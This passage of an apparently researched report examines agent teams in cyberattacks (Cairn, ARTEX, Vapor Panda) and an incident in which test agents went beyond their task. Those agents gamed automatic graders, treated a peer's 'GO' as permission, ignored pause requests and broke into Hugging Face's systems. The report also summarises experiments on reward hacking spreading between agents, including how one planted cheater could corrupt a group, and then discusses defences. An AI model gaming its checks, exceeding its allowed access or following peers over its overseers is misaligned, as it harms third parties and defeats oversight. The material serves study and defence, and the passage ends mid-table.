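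In a second case, attackers moved quickly through a network without an elaborate team of agents. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a report by the security company Kaspersky on attacks against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and spent about a day looking around. Two weeks later they installed a program that ran commands from a language model on their own server, using an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI. The model mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it spread to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. The attackers took three to four days to go from installing the program to controlling the administrators' accounts. The account mentions only one model planning and issuing commands, so speed inside a network isn't by itself a sign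 that agents are coordinating.

### Cairn and the online shops

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Developers have built agent tools for this work, such as Cairn, an open-source program that can also work on other kinds of problems. Criminals can use these tools to attack systems without permission.

*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a report from the security company NorForge, describes how Cairn works. The operator sets up a project with a starting point and a goal. Agents choose a step, carry it out and post what they discover as a "fact" on a blackboard, a record that every agent on the project can read. The operator can also post hints there. The agents use the facts and hints to choose further steps until one path reaches the goal. This arrangement resembles the forum in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

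Some Cairn operators left their web-based control panels open to anyone who found them. Snorre identified more than 20 panels that probably belonged to criminals. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-language operation that wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems. The operation appeared to feed tasks to its agents automatically. A typical task listed shopping sites with known traffic levels, where a program had already checked that customers could place orders.

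*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters report, attributes a hacking campaign to a single hacker who left nearly all the work to AI agents. The agents attacked over 1,200 online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful attack took about 23 hours and cost about $50 in tokens. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) repeats Reuters' main figures. The agents ran on DeepSeek and Claude Code, according to *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026).

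About one attempt in 12 therefore succeeded. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the cost of the whole campaign at about $5,000. Since 100 successes at $50 each come to $5,000, the $50 probably includes the cost of failed attempts. Each attempt would then cost about $4, so an operator could afford many failures.

The damage is less clear than the number of break-ins. Reuters couldn't determine whether the hacker stole data, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held none. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by one of its suppliers. Other users of Cairn did more obvious harm. Harrison Dupré reports that one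 took credit card details, and Arghire's *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026) counts at least three criminal operators who used the tool for lasting access and theft.

Coordination probably had little to do with the number of sites attacked. Each project has its own blackboard, so agents attacking one shop did not use it to share findings with agents attacking another. An operator could cover 1,200 shops with 1,200 separate copies. Coordination could have affected the success rate at each shop, where several agents might follow different paths and combine what they found. If separate copies with the same budget had succeeded at 5% of the shops instead of about 8%, they would have broken into 60 shops instead of 100, and coordination would account for the other 40. Nobody knows the real success rate for separate copies, so coordination could account for none of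 the break-ins.

The model's skill clearly mattered. Snorre told Reuters that some of the agents' solutions were not straightforward and beyond the ability of beginners who only run other people's programs. But one agent could produce a clever solution as easily as several could.

The open panels may contain the data to narrow this down. They record each project as a graph of steps from the start to the goal, so a researcher could count the successful projects in which a path to the goal used a fact another agent had posted. That count would be an upper limit on the successes that needed shared facts, because an agent might have found the same fact alone. An experiment on test shops that switched the blackboard on for only some groups of agents would give a more direct answer.

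### How ARTEX organises its agents

ARTEX, another penetration-testing tool, became much more widespread than Cairn after its developer released it openly in July 2026. Operators run it on their own servers and control it through a web page called a console.

Zorz describes a campaign in which CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a main agent handing work to planning agents and worker agents. These agents record what they learn in a shared graph, which can link each discovery to the system it came from and to whatever it makes possible next. If a worker finds a configuration file, for example, a planner can later connect it with a password that another worker found elsewhere. When one route into a network fails, the agents can return to the graph and try another.

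ARTEX thus combines a lead agent with a shared record. Results from harmless tasks are mixed on how well this should work. Wang and colleagues found that teams benefited from a shared forum but not from a lead agent. Kim and colleagues found that teams with a lead agent did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, which resemble hacking more than most of their other tests do. But attackers who break into a large network may be able to divide the work more easily than agents solving a short exercise.

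The shared graph also serves as a memory, which even a single agent would need during a long attack to avoid repeating its work. If ARTEX did worse without its graph, that wouldn't prove that communication between agents had helped. The right comparison would be between ARTEX and a single agent that keeps the same kind of graph.

### How far ARTEX has spread

Anyone scanning the internet can find ARTEX consoles that operators have left visible. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November by the security company Check Point, counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), published the same day, reported 1,465 hosts from scans by the company Censys. The two counts of live systems are fairly close for separate scans.

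The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a much higher later count of 8,427 visible consoles, which researchers found between 1 June and 24 November. About 4,200 were online in the last week. The total includes many that had already disappeared, since half stayed reachable for eight days or less. It also counts a console twice if the operator moved it to a new address.

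The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, and 7,596 of the consoles first appeared after that. An English translation came out the same day, and people had copied it more than 6,900 times by late November. The withdrawal clearly didn't stop the spread, but it may not have caused the increase either. In August, fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week, but judging by the figures, 831 had appeared before the withdrawal, so growth had already begun. News coverage of attacks was also drawing attention to the tool at about the same time.

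These figures indicate how many people or groups could run a team of agents without building one themselves. They don't count attackers, because many consoles belong to researchers and to security teams testing their own employers' systems, and one operator can run several. But scans also miss consoles that operators have hidden. The number of confirmed attacks is far smaller than these counts.

Some of ARTEX's users were certainly malicious. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign in which an unidentified operator took data from financial institutions. Lake links the tool to several groups of attackers, and Zorz mentions a Microsoft report about another group, Storm-0940.

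### Vapor Panda's campaign

The most detailed account of an attack with ARTEX concerns Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group it links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group ran ARTEX on DeepSeek and another commercial model. The attacks began on 17 October 2026 and came from a single ARTEX controller. Over the next 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

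CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the network after the break-in at nine organisations. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) adds that the group tried passwords or searched for login details at at least 12 others. The confirmed cases are about 4.5% of the targets, which is a minimum because CrowdStrike can't see everything that happens inside other organisations' networks. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a probable one at a third. It also notes that CrowdStrike cites no confirmation from a victim or a government.

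In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, enough to fill a model's working memory of 200,000 tokens 7,000 times. Much of this was probably repeated text, since an agent usually rereads its instructions and earlier results at each step. The attack was still far too long for one model to hold in memory at once, but the token count doesn't measure how much useful information the agents exchanged.

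bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026) also reports a speed of over 1,500 commands an hour, 37 times that of human operators. This suggests that several agents were working at once, but separate copies could reach the same speed without coordinating. CrowdStrike similarly concludes that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand. Both comparisons show the value of automation, but not how much of it came from coordination.

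People still made important contributions. Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show the operator stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. At one Greek government body, the operator gave the agents login keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably never replaced these keys, and the agents used them to read mailboxes, where they found network settings in a sent message. They reached the internal network by combining these settings with another key from the operator, which apparently came from an email leak in May 2024.

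This intrusion depended on an old security failure and on stolen material from a person. Without the 2022 keys, the agents would have needed another way in. The model had to be able to use the keys and identify the settings in the message as valuable. Coordination could have helped if one agent found the settings and another used them, but a single agent with good notes could have done both. It isn't clear from the published accounts which agent did what. Researchers might be able to find out from CrowdStrike's transcripts, and might also be able to measure how often one agent's discovery changed what another did.

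Other operators seem to have been less involved. Check Point looked inside consoles and found that attackers could set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human help. The two accounts may both be accurate, since spies who want a particular ministry's email have reason to supervise closely, while criminals who will accept any vulnerable shop as a target can let the agents run. In both cases a person chose the goal, whereas the OpenAI agents reached outside systems without orders.

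### Targets and confirmed breaches

A large number of targets can make an attack sound much more successful than it was. For the main cases, the table lists the number of targets separately from the number of successful attacks.

| Case | How the agents worked | Targets | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's 2025 case** | Groups of Claude instances | About 30 | A small number of break-ins |
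| **Unit 42's operator** | One agent, plus work by hand | Over 460 | By hand, data from 3 organisations and commands run on 11 systems; no full compromise by the agent |
| **Cairn and the online shops** | Agents sharing a blackboard | Over 1,200 sites | Sites of more than 100 companies |
| **Vapor Panda** | Lead, planning and worker agents sharing a graph | Over 200 | Later-stage activity at 9 organisations |

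The table does not provide a fair comparison between teams and single agents. The Cairn campaign chose its victims from a huge number of online shops, whereas Vapor Panda wanted access to ministries and defence firms. The Cairn figure counts websites that agents broke into, sometimes without reaching anything sensitive, while CrowdStrike counted organisations where the attackers went on to act inside the network. The models also differed, even among operators using DeepSeek, because the company has released different versions.

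Most of the figures come from security vendors, which sell protection against such attacks and benefit when the threat looks serious. Anthropic also had reasons to present its detection of the campaign favorably. These incentives don't make the figures false. Unit 42, for example, reported that the autonomous attacks had failed, a less dramatic result than it could have claimed. But outsiders usually can't check the underlying evidence, and news reports that repeat a vendor's figure don't add independent support.

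The known cases may also be unusual. The operator Unit 42 described came to light because the agent accidentally made the operator's files public. Cairn's users left panels open, and Vapor Panda's controller sometimes exposed its own tools and transcripts. More careful operators may be better attackers, in which case the known cases understate what agent teams can do. Careless operators may also attack more targets because they don't mind being noticed, which would make the typical campaign look larger than it is.

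### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers can't tell from real attacks what would have happened if the same agents had not coordinated. They could find out by running the same model with the same total budget in four set-ups on purpose-built test networks.

| Set-up | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| **One agent that keeps its own record of findings** | Starting point |
| **Separate copies, each with its own record** | Several agents search in parallel |
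| **Copies that share one record** | Agents can use each other's findings |
| **Lead, planning and worker agents that share one record** | A lead agent divides the work |

The difference between the second and third rows would measure the value of sharing findings, and the difference between the third and fourth would measure the value of a lead agent. Their sum would be the harm that coordination adds in the formula for *H*, measured in break-ins on the test networks. Either difference could be negative.

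The other explanations need separate tests. Repeating all four set-ups with a stronger and a weaker model would show whether skill matters more than teamwork. To measure the role of old security failures, researchers could run the agents on networks with long-known flaws and then on the same networks with those flaws repaired. They would also have to give every set-up the same human hints at the same points, or none. Otherwise, an operator who gives more attention to a team could make it look better than it is.

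Such a study would have to be fairly large if most attacks fail, as they did in the Cairn campaign. Let *p*₁ be the success rate with coordination and *p*₂ the rate without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

test systems for each set-up. With rates of 8% and 5%, *n* is about 1,050. If the researchers made the systems easier to attack, so that the rates were 50% and 31%, they would need only about 100. Testing every set-up on copies of the same systems could reduce the number further, because differences in difficulty between systems would then matter less.

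Coordination may help most where a single agent rarely succeeds, as it did in Wang and colleagues' mathematics task. Testing on a network that one agent can break into half the time may therefore hide the advantage that a team has against a well-defended ministry. Researchers could start with easy systems and gradually make them harder to see whether the team's advantage grows. Fang and colleagues' comparison suggests that it might, because their team did best relative to a single agent when nobody told the agents where the flaws were.

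## Harmful group behaviour that no one ordered

A group of agents can also do harm that its operator neither ordered nor expected. This is misalignment rather than misuse, though the victim may not be able to tell which it was. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. If agents can draw one another into an attack like this, a malicious person or organization might try to start one in someone else's group.

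### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

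Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up and often looked for ways to cheat. They also discovered that they could communicate through a shared internal service, which they used as an improvised message board.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it,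 even though agents recognised that it was outside their task.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another, unnamed service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets.

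Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Outside researchers also found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents had used the wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that it hadn't disclosed this episode. A few days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions.

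### What the agents shared

At first, the agents on the message board mostly asked each other for help. Later they mostly exchanged ideas for cheating, along with tools, login details and the results of experiments. One agent posted working Hugging Face login details it had found, and another later used them to get further into the company's systems. This is clearer evidence of agents building on each other's discoveries than there is in the published accounts of Vapor Panda's campaign.

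The agents also developed a partly centralised form of coordination. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The agents used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, though some ignored requests to pause and blocked their teammates' work.

Agents could also talk each other out of their doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system but reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. It paused until another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

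METR found that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a lot of time. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test but gave the others useful information. But METR couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents gained nothing from the attack because they had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test.

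OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which it deliberately let agents work together. If so, teaching agents to cooperate had a harmful side effect even though no one maliciously exploited their cooperation.

### What is disputed

The two investigations stress different motives. OpenAI lists searching for solutions online as a main reason for the agents' behaviour, whereas METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some news coverage overstated what happened. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) says that roughly 1,200 agents carried out the hack and hid their tracks from human researchers. METR counted 700 attackers, and both investigations found that the agents were trying to deceive automatic graders.

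METR's inquiry was only partly independent. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and six of the seven questions the two organisations agreed on closely matched ones METR had already published. But OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, asked for the seventh question and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report says otherwise.

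There is more dispute about what OpenAI knew beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and on 27 June a security tool raised an alarm that staff traced to the board. Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a later security incident in July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring and that the executives wanted the tests to go ahead quickly. In the wiki case, Fortune reports a claim that executives pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

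### How cheating spreads between agents

The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can join in one another's bad behaviour, but it had no control group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on a milder form of this behaviour, reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

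Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests. One test required a wrong answer, so correct programs always failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record included a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

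The acceptance label explains part of this effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that passes the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. None of the work was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two programming problems, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

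### What an attacker could do with one member

An attacker who controls one agent in somebody else's group, or who can write to a record that the group reads, might try to corrupt the other agents by example. Vaid's results suggest that one example could be enough. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
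| **gpt-5.6-luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **gpt-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **gpt-5.6-terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three models, the first cheat had a much larger effect than the next two together. Whether the behaviour then keeps spreading depends on how many agents read each member's work. If *k* agents read it, and a cheat raises each reader's chance of cheating by *q*, the cheat produces about *k* × *q* new cheats. Early on, the number of cheats grows from one step to the next if

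*k* × *q* > 1

If six agents see each cheat, it will lead to more than one further cheat on average only if seeing it raises each agent's chance of cheating by more than 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. In one experiment, 76% of agents cheated after seeing one of six teammates cheat. In another, 14% cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly. If these results are comparable, the increase is about 62 points, and each cheat would lead to nearly four more. If all of a company's agents read the same record, a much smaller increase would be enough for cheating to spread.

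Cheating does not always spread. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second programming problem, which accounted for a third of submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. An attacker would therefore need a group that runs on a susceptible model and has a problem that invites cheating. Almost all the evidence on how cheating spreads comes from gpt-5.6-luna, which ran about 16,000 of the agents and was the only model used in the networks.

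It is also unclear how much of the cheating in the networks was due to the planted agent. Each network had 191 other agents, and about 21 of them (11%) cheated in the first round. At most six of those 21 could see the planted agent's work. The rest must have cheated for another reason, such as seeing honest neighbours fail. Every network contained a planted cheater, so Vaid can't say how much cheating would have occurred without one.

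The attack would face some obstacles. Only 11 of 84 agents copied an example of the cheat written by the experimenters, whereas 48 of 84 copied one written by another agent, though an attacker could have a model write it. A chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat made no difference, but an honest agent's warning reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. Warnings worked less well once the record had accepted the cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, but the habit barely carried over to fresh agents that took over with only written notes. Of these, 39% cheated, compared with 32% without that history.

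The weakest step in the inference is from cheating on a task to attacking someone. The cheats in these experiments helped agents pass their own tests and hurt nobody outside the group. An attacker who wanted a company's agents to steal its customers' data would have to get them to copy behaviour that doesn't help with their work, or disguise it as behaviour that does. The Hugging Face case suggests this is possible, since agents there joined a real attack when they thought it would help them cheat. But those agents had reduced safeguards and often impossible tasks, and no outsider was steering them.

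The attacker would also have to direct the behaviour at a chosen target. In Vaid's experiments, agents repeated a type of behaviour, but nobody tried to direct it at a particular victim. The agent that took "GO" as permission shows one way to do this, because an outsider who could post on the board might have written the same word. The wiki posts make this more than a remote possibility, since other people may be able to add messages when agents communicate on public websites. No one has reported such an attack, and Vaid's networks of identical agents are a poor guide to company systems that mix different models, permissions and human checks.

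An attacker could also build a similar group from scratch. In its technical report, OpenAI warns that attackers will refine such groups and use them deliberately. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Dalton of OpenAI made the same forecast in August. Attackers have since used coordinated agents in the ARTEX campaigns, though that doesn't show they copied OpenAI's. Building a group is probably easier than corrupting an existing one, because the attacker can choose the model and the safeguards.

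### Does intent matter?

There is a good case for judging OpenAI differently from a gang that planned the same break-in. The company didn't want to harm Hugging Face, and it shut the models down when it realised what they had done, whereas a gang would try again. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), objects to calling the agents "rogue" because they did what OpenAI asked, though by cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) argues instead that describing the case as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue plays it down and misses the point.

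Others think the company's intentions excuse very little. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, quoted in Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), points out that people designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs. Marcus argues that OpenAI's board should be liable if it doesn't replace the management.

Both views are compatible if responsibility depends on what an operator could foresee as well as what it wanted. Wanting the harm makes an operator more blameworthy, but ignoring clear warnings is also a serious fault. After OpenAI published its reports, operators could less plausibly claim that nobody expected such an attack. A malicious operator could even exploit this excuse by giving agents an impossible task, few safeguards and a route to a rival's systems, then calling the result an accident. This would be misuse if the operator expected the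 break-in, but outsiders might find that expectation as hard to prove as a manager's reasons for choosing a pricing program.

A victim has to defend itself in much the same way whether or not anyone intended the attack. Forrester (2026) quotes the security expert Clinton as saying that an agent drifting from its operator's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". Hugging Face, for example, had to replace its stolen login details before anyone knew whether criminals had taken them.

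Intent matters much more for measures that the operator must choose to apply. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software of its public products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. A careful developer will use such safeguards, but a criminal will leave them out. A criminal who assembles a whole team can also choose agents that won't object, but if they control only one agent in someone else's group, honest agents may warn the rest.

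## Ways to detect and limit harmful agent teams

Since malicious operators leave out safeguards, other people have to limit what a harmful agent team can do. Developers can test models before release, AI providers can monitor how customers use them, platforms can look for accounts under common control, and potential victims can secure their systems. Most of these defences work against misuse whether or not the agents coordinate. Some may catch uncoordinated copies of an agent more easily than a well-run team.

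### Safety tests of groups

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, developers tested the security of leading models only one system at a time. They cite an experiment that shows what such tests can miss. Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. The task was to produce code with security flaws. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When Claude did the difficult parts and Llama the openly harmful ones, they succeeded 43% of the time.

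Both models are old, but newer ones could divide work the same way. A person or a simple program can pass the parts back and forth, so the result is evidence that combining different models is dangerous, not that coordination between agents is.

Hammond and colleagues want developers to test whether several agents can overcome safeguards that stop a single agent, and whether a group can keep cooperating when one member is malicious. They also suggest testing whether agents can jointly manipulate people or extract private information, and whether an attack can spread from one agent to another.

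Some safety benchmarks now test groups of agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks by the main source of pressure on the agent. In nine, that source is interaction between agents, and in four, it is a user who openly asks for something harmful. A criminal who directs a team of agents combines the two, but the classification doesn't show how many benchmarks cover that combination because it lists only one main source for each. Li and colleagues also found that more realistic benchmarks tend to report more unsafe behaviour, yet only five of the 40 run agents with real tools in isolated systems or on live websites.

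Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found little agreement among the rankings. Kendall's *W* was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, so a model that looks safe on one benchmark may look unsafe on another. None of the benchmarks tested groups, and a single model's score is probably an even weaker guide to how a team will behave.

A team's behaviour can also depend on which agent speaks first. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the example of two agents that reach a different plan if the second one proposes first. They argue that developers should evaluate a multi-agent system as a whole, which means running the same team many times. There are also many possible teams to test, since twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before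 anyone varies their roles or instructions. Testing models from different companies together requires those companies to cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could help arrange this.

An operator can get around such tests by using a combination that nobody tested, or a model whose developer ignored the results. Tests reduce harm only if they lead someone to change, restrict or withhold a model, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test, shows that researchers need to isolate the groups of agents they test.

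### Linking related accounts and requests

An AI provider may be able to detect a harmful plan that is split across several accounts. Suppose one account asks for a list of board members, another for an analysis of a chief executive's writing style, and a third for a payment request in that style. Each request could have an innocent purpose. If the accounts share a payment card or a network address, or are always active at the same times, the provider can assess the requests together and suspend all three accounts.

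Providers act against groups of accounts. Anthropic ended the 2025 espionage campaign on its service, and SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets connected to them. Google also used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems. These cases show that providers can stop some harmful operators, but they don't show what share providers catch or how often they suspend innocent customers.

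An operator can make the links harder to find by using several providers. If a job takes 12 requests and the operator spreads them evenly over four companies, each sees only three. An attacker can also use a victim's account. In one intrusion that Google described, the attacker entered an organisation's cloud account with an exposed access token, turned on AI services and requested more computing power. To the provider, such requests appear to come from an established customer. Resellers cause a similar problem because they can mix many buyers' requests in their own accounts. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames the low cost of recent attacks largely on freely available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

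Open-weight models limit monitoring more firmly, because no AI provider sees the requests when operators run these models on their own computers. If an operator rents computers instead, the rental company may notice heavy processor use, but lawful AI work looks much the same. Monitoring by providers can push operators towards open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Teamwork may narrow this gap, since Wang and colleagues found that teams of agents using a small model sometimes did better than a much stronger model for the same price.

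Providers could also warn each other. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes that the United States and China share information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts and patterns of behaviour. He also wants common safeguards to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the least restrictive model in either country. Michael O'Hanlon, responding in the same collection, supports these ideas but doubts they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. He notes that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology because computers lack the large, distinctive facilities that inspectors can look for.

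Connecting requests across accounts reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep and analyse more of what its customers write. Those customers include doctors, lawyers and journalists, and a store of their linked requests would be valuable to thieves and governments. Providers could reduce this risk by comparing only payment and network details until they have a specific reason to read the content, but they would then miss operators who use different details for each account.

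### Identifiers and activity records

If an agent carried an identifier, the websites and other agents it dealt with could learn which system it was and perhaps who was responsible for it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed this in *IDs for AI Systems* and described a broader set of tools in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Drawing on both papers, Hammond and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help agents decide whom to trust and help investigators find suspicious patterns in a network. For example, if one person ran 500 agents that posed as residents opposed to a new road, identifiers that named the operator would show that the same person ran them all.

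Hammond and colleagues also recommend tamper-evident logs, records of activity that nobody can secretly alter. In one type, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest one. With reliable logs from several agents, an investigator could work out which agent assigned a task and which carried it out. The investigator might also learn how often one agent's discovery changed what another did, which is still unknown for the real cyberattacks.

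A malicious operator can leave out the identifier and the log, or use a stolen identifier. The system therefore needs a penalty for agents without valid credentials. For example, a bank could refuse their payments, and a social network could limit how often they post. But an agent can avoid these limits by posing as a person, so using identifiers for agents may also require people to prove that they are human.

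Hammond and colleagues propose identifiers but do not claim that they have reduced misuse. They expect companies to build some of the infrastructure, such as protocols that let agents communicate, for commercial reasons. Companies have less reason to pay for tools for reporting incidents, so governments may need to support those. Another proposal, a way to undo an agent's actions, could reverse a fraudulent payment if the bank acted in time. It would not help with stolen data, because the thief would still know what the data contained.

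### Correlated timing, content and targets

Platforms and security companies usually can't see what happens inside an agent team, but they can look for accounts or attacks that resemble each other more than independent ones would.

Suppose two accounts each post in 20 different minutes of a day. If they choose these minutes at random, the average number that they share is

20 × 20 / 1,440 ≈ 0.3

People don't post at random times. If they did, the chance that two users would post in ten or more of the same minutes would be far below one in a billion, so a pair that did would probably be connected. But if both users post only between eight and ten in the evening, they share on average 20 × 20 / 120 ≈ 3.3 minutes, and the chance of sharing ten or more is about 1 in 8,000. A platform with 100,000 such users has about 5 billion pairs, so around 600,000 pairs of strangers would share ten or more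 minutes on a single evening.

A useful detector compares accounts with real people who have similar habits, and looks for patterns that last for days or involve many accounts. It can also check whether accounts that are active at the same times repeat the same unusual phrases, link to the same new website or reply to the same journalist. In a cyberattack, several companies may see the same commands from the same controller.

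Operators can easily vary the wording and timing of posts, as Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do, but the target is harder to hide. Agents meant to discredit an election official eventually have to mention that official. Genuine critics mention the official too, so mentions alone are not enough to identify the agents.

Similar behaviour is also an unreliable sign of coordination. Fifty copies of one model with the same instructions may write alike and choose the same targets without ever exchanging a message, so a detector that relies on similarity may mistake them for a team. It may also miss a coordinated team, which can divide up the targets and assign each agent a different style.

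### False alarms and lawful campaigns

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if harmful groups are rare. Suppose a platform has 100,000 groups of accounts and 1% of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious groups and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then produces

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 true alarms

99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950 false alarms

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged groups, or about 15%, are malicious. In general, if *b* is the share of groups that are malicious, *t* the share of these that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless groups that it flags, the share of alarms that are true is

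*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
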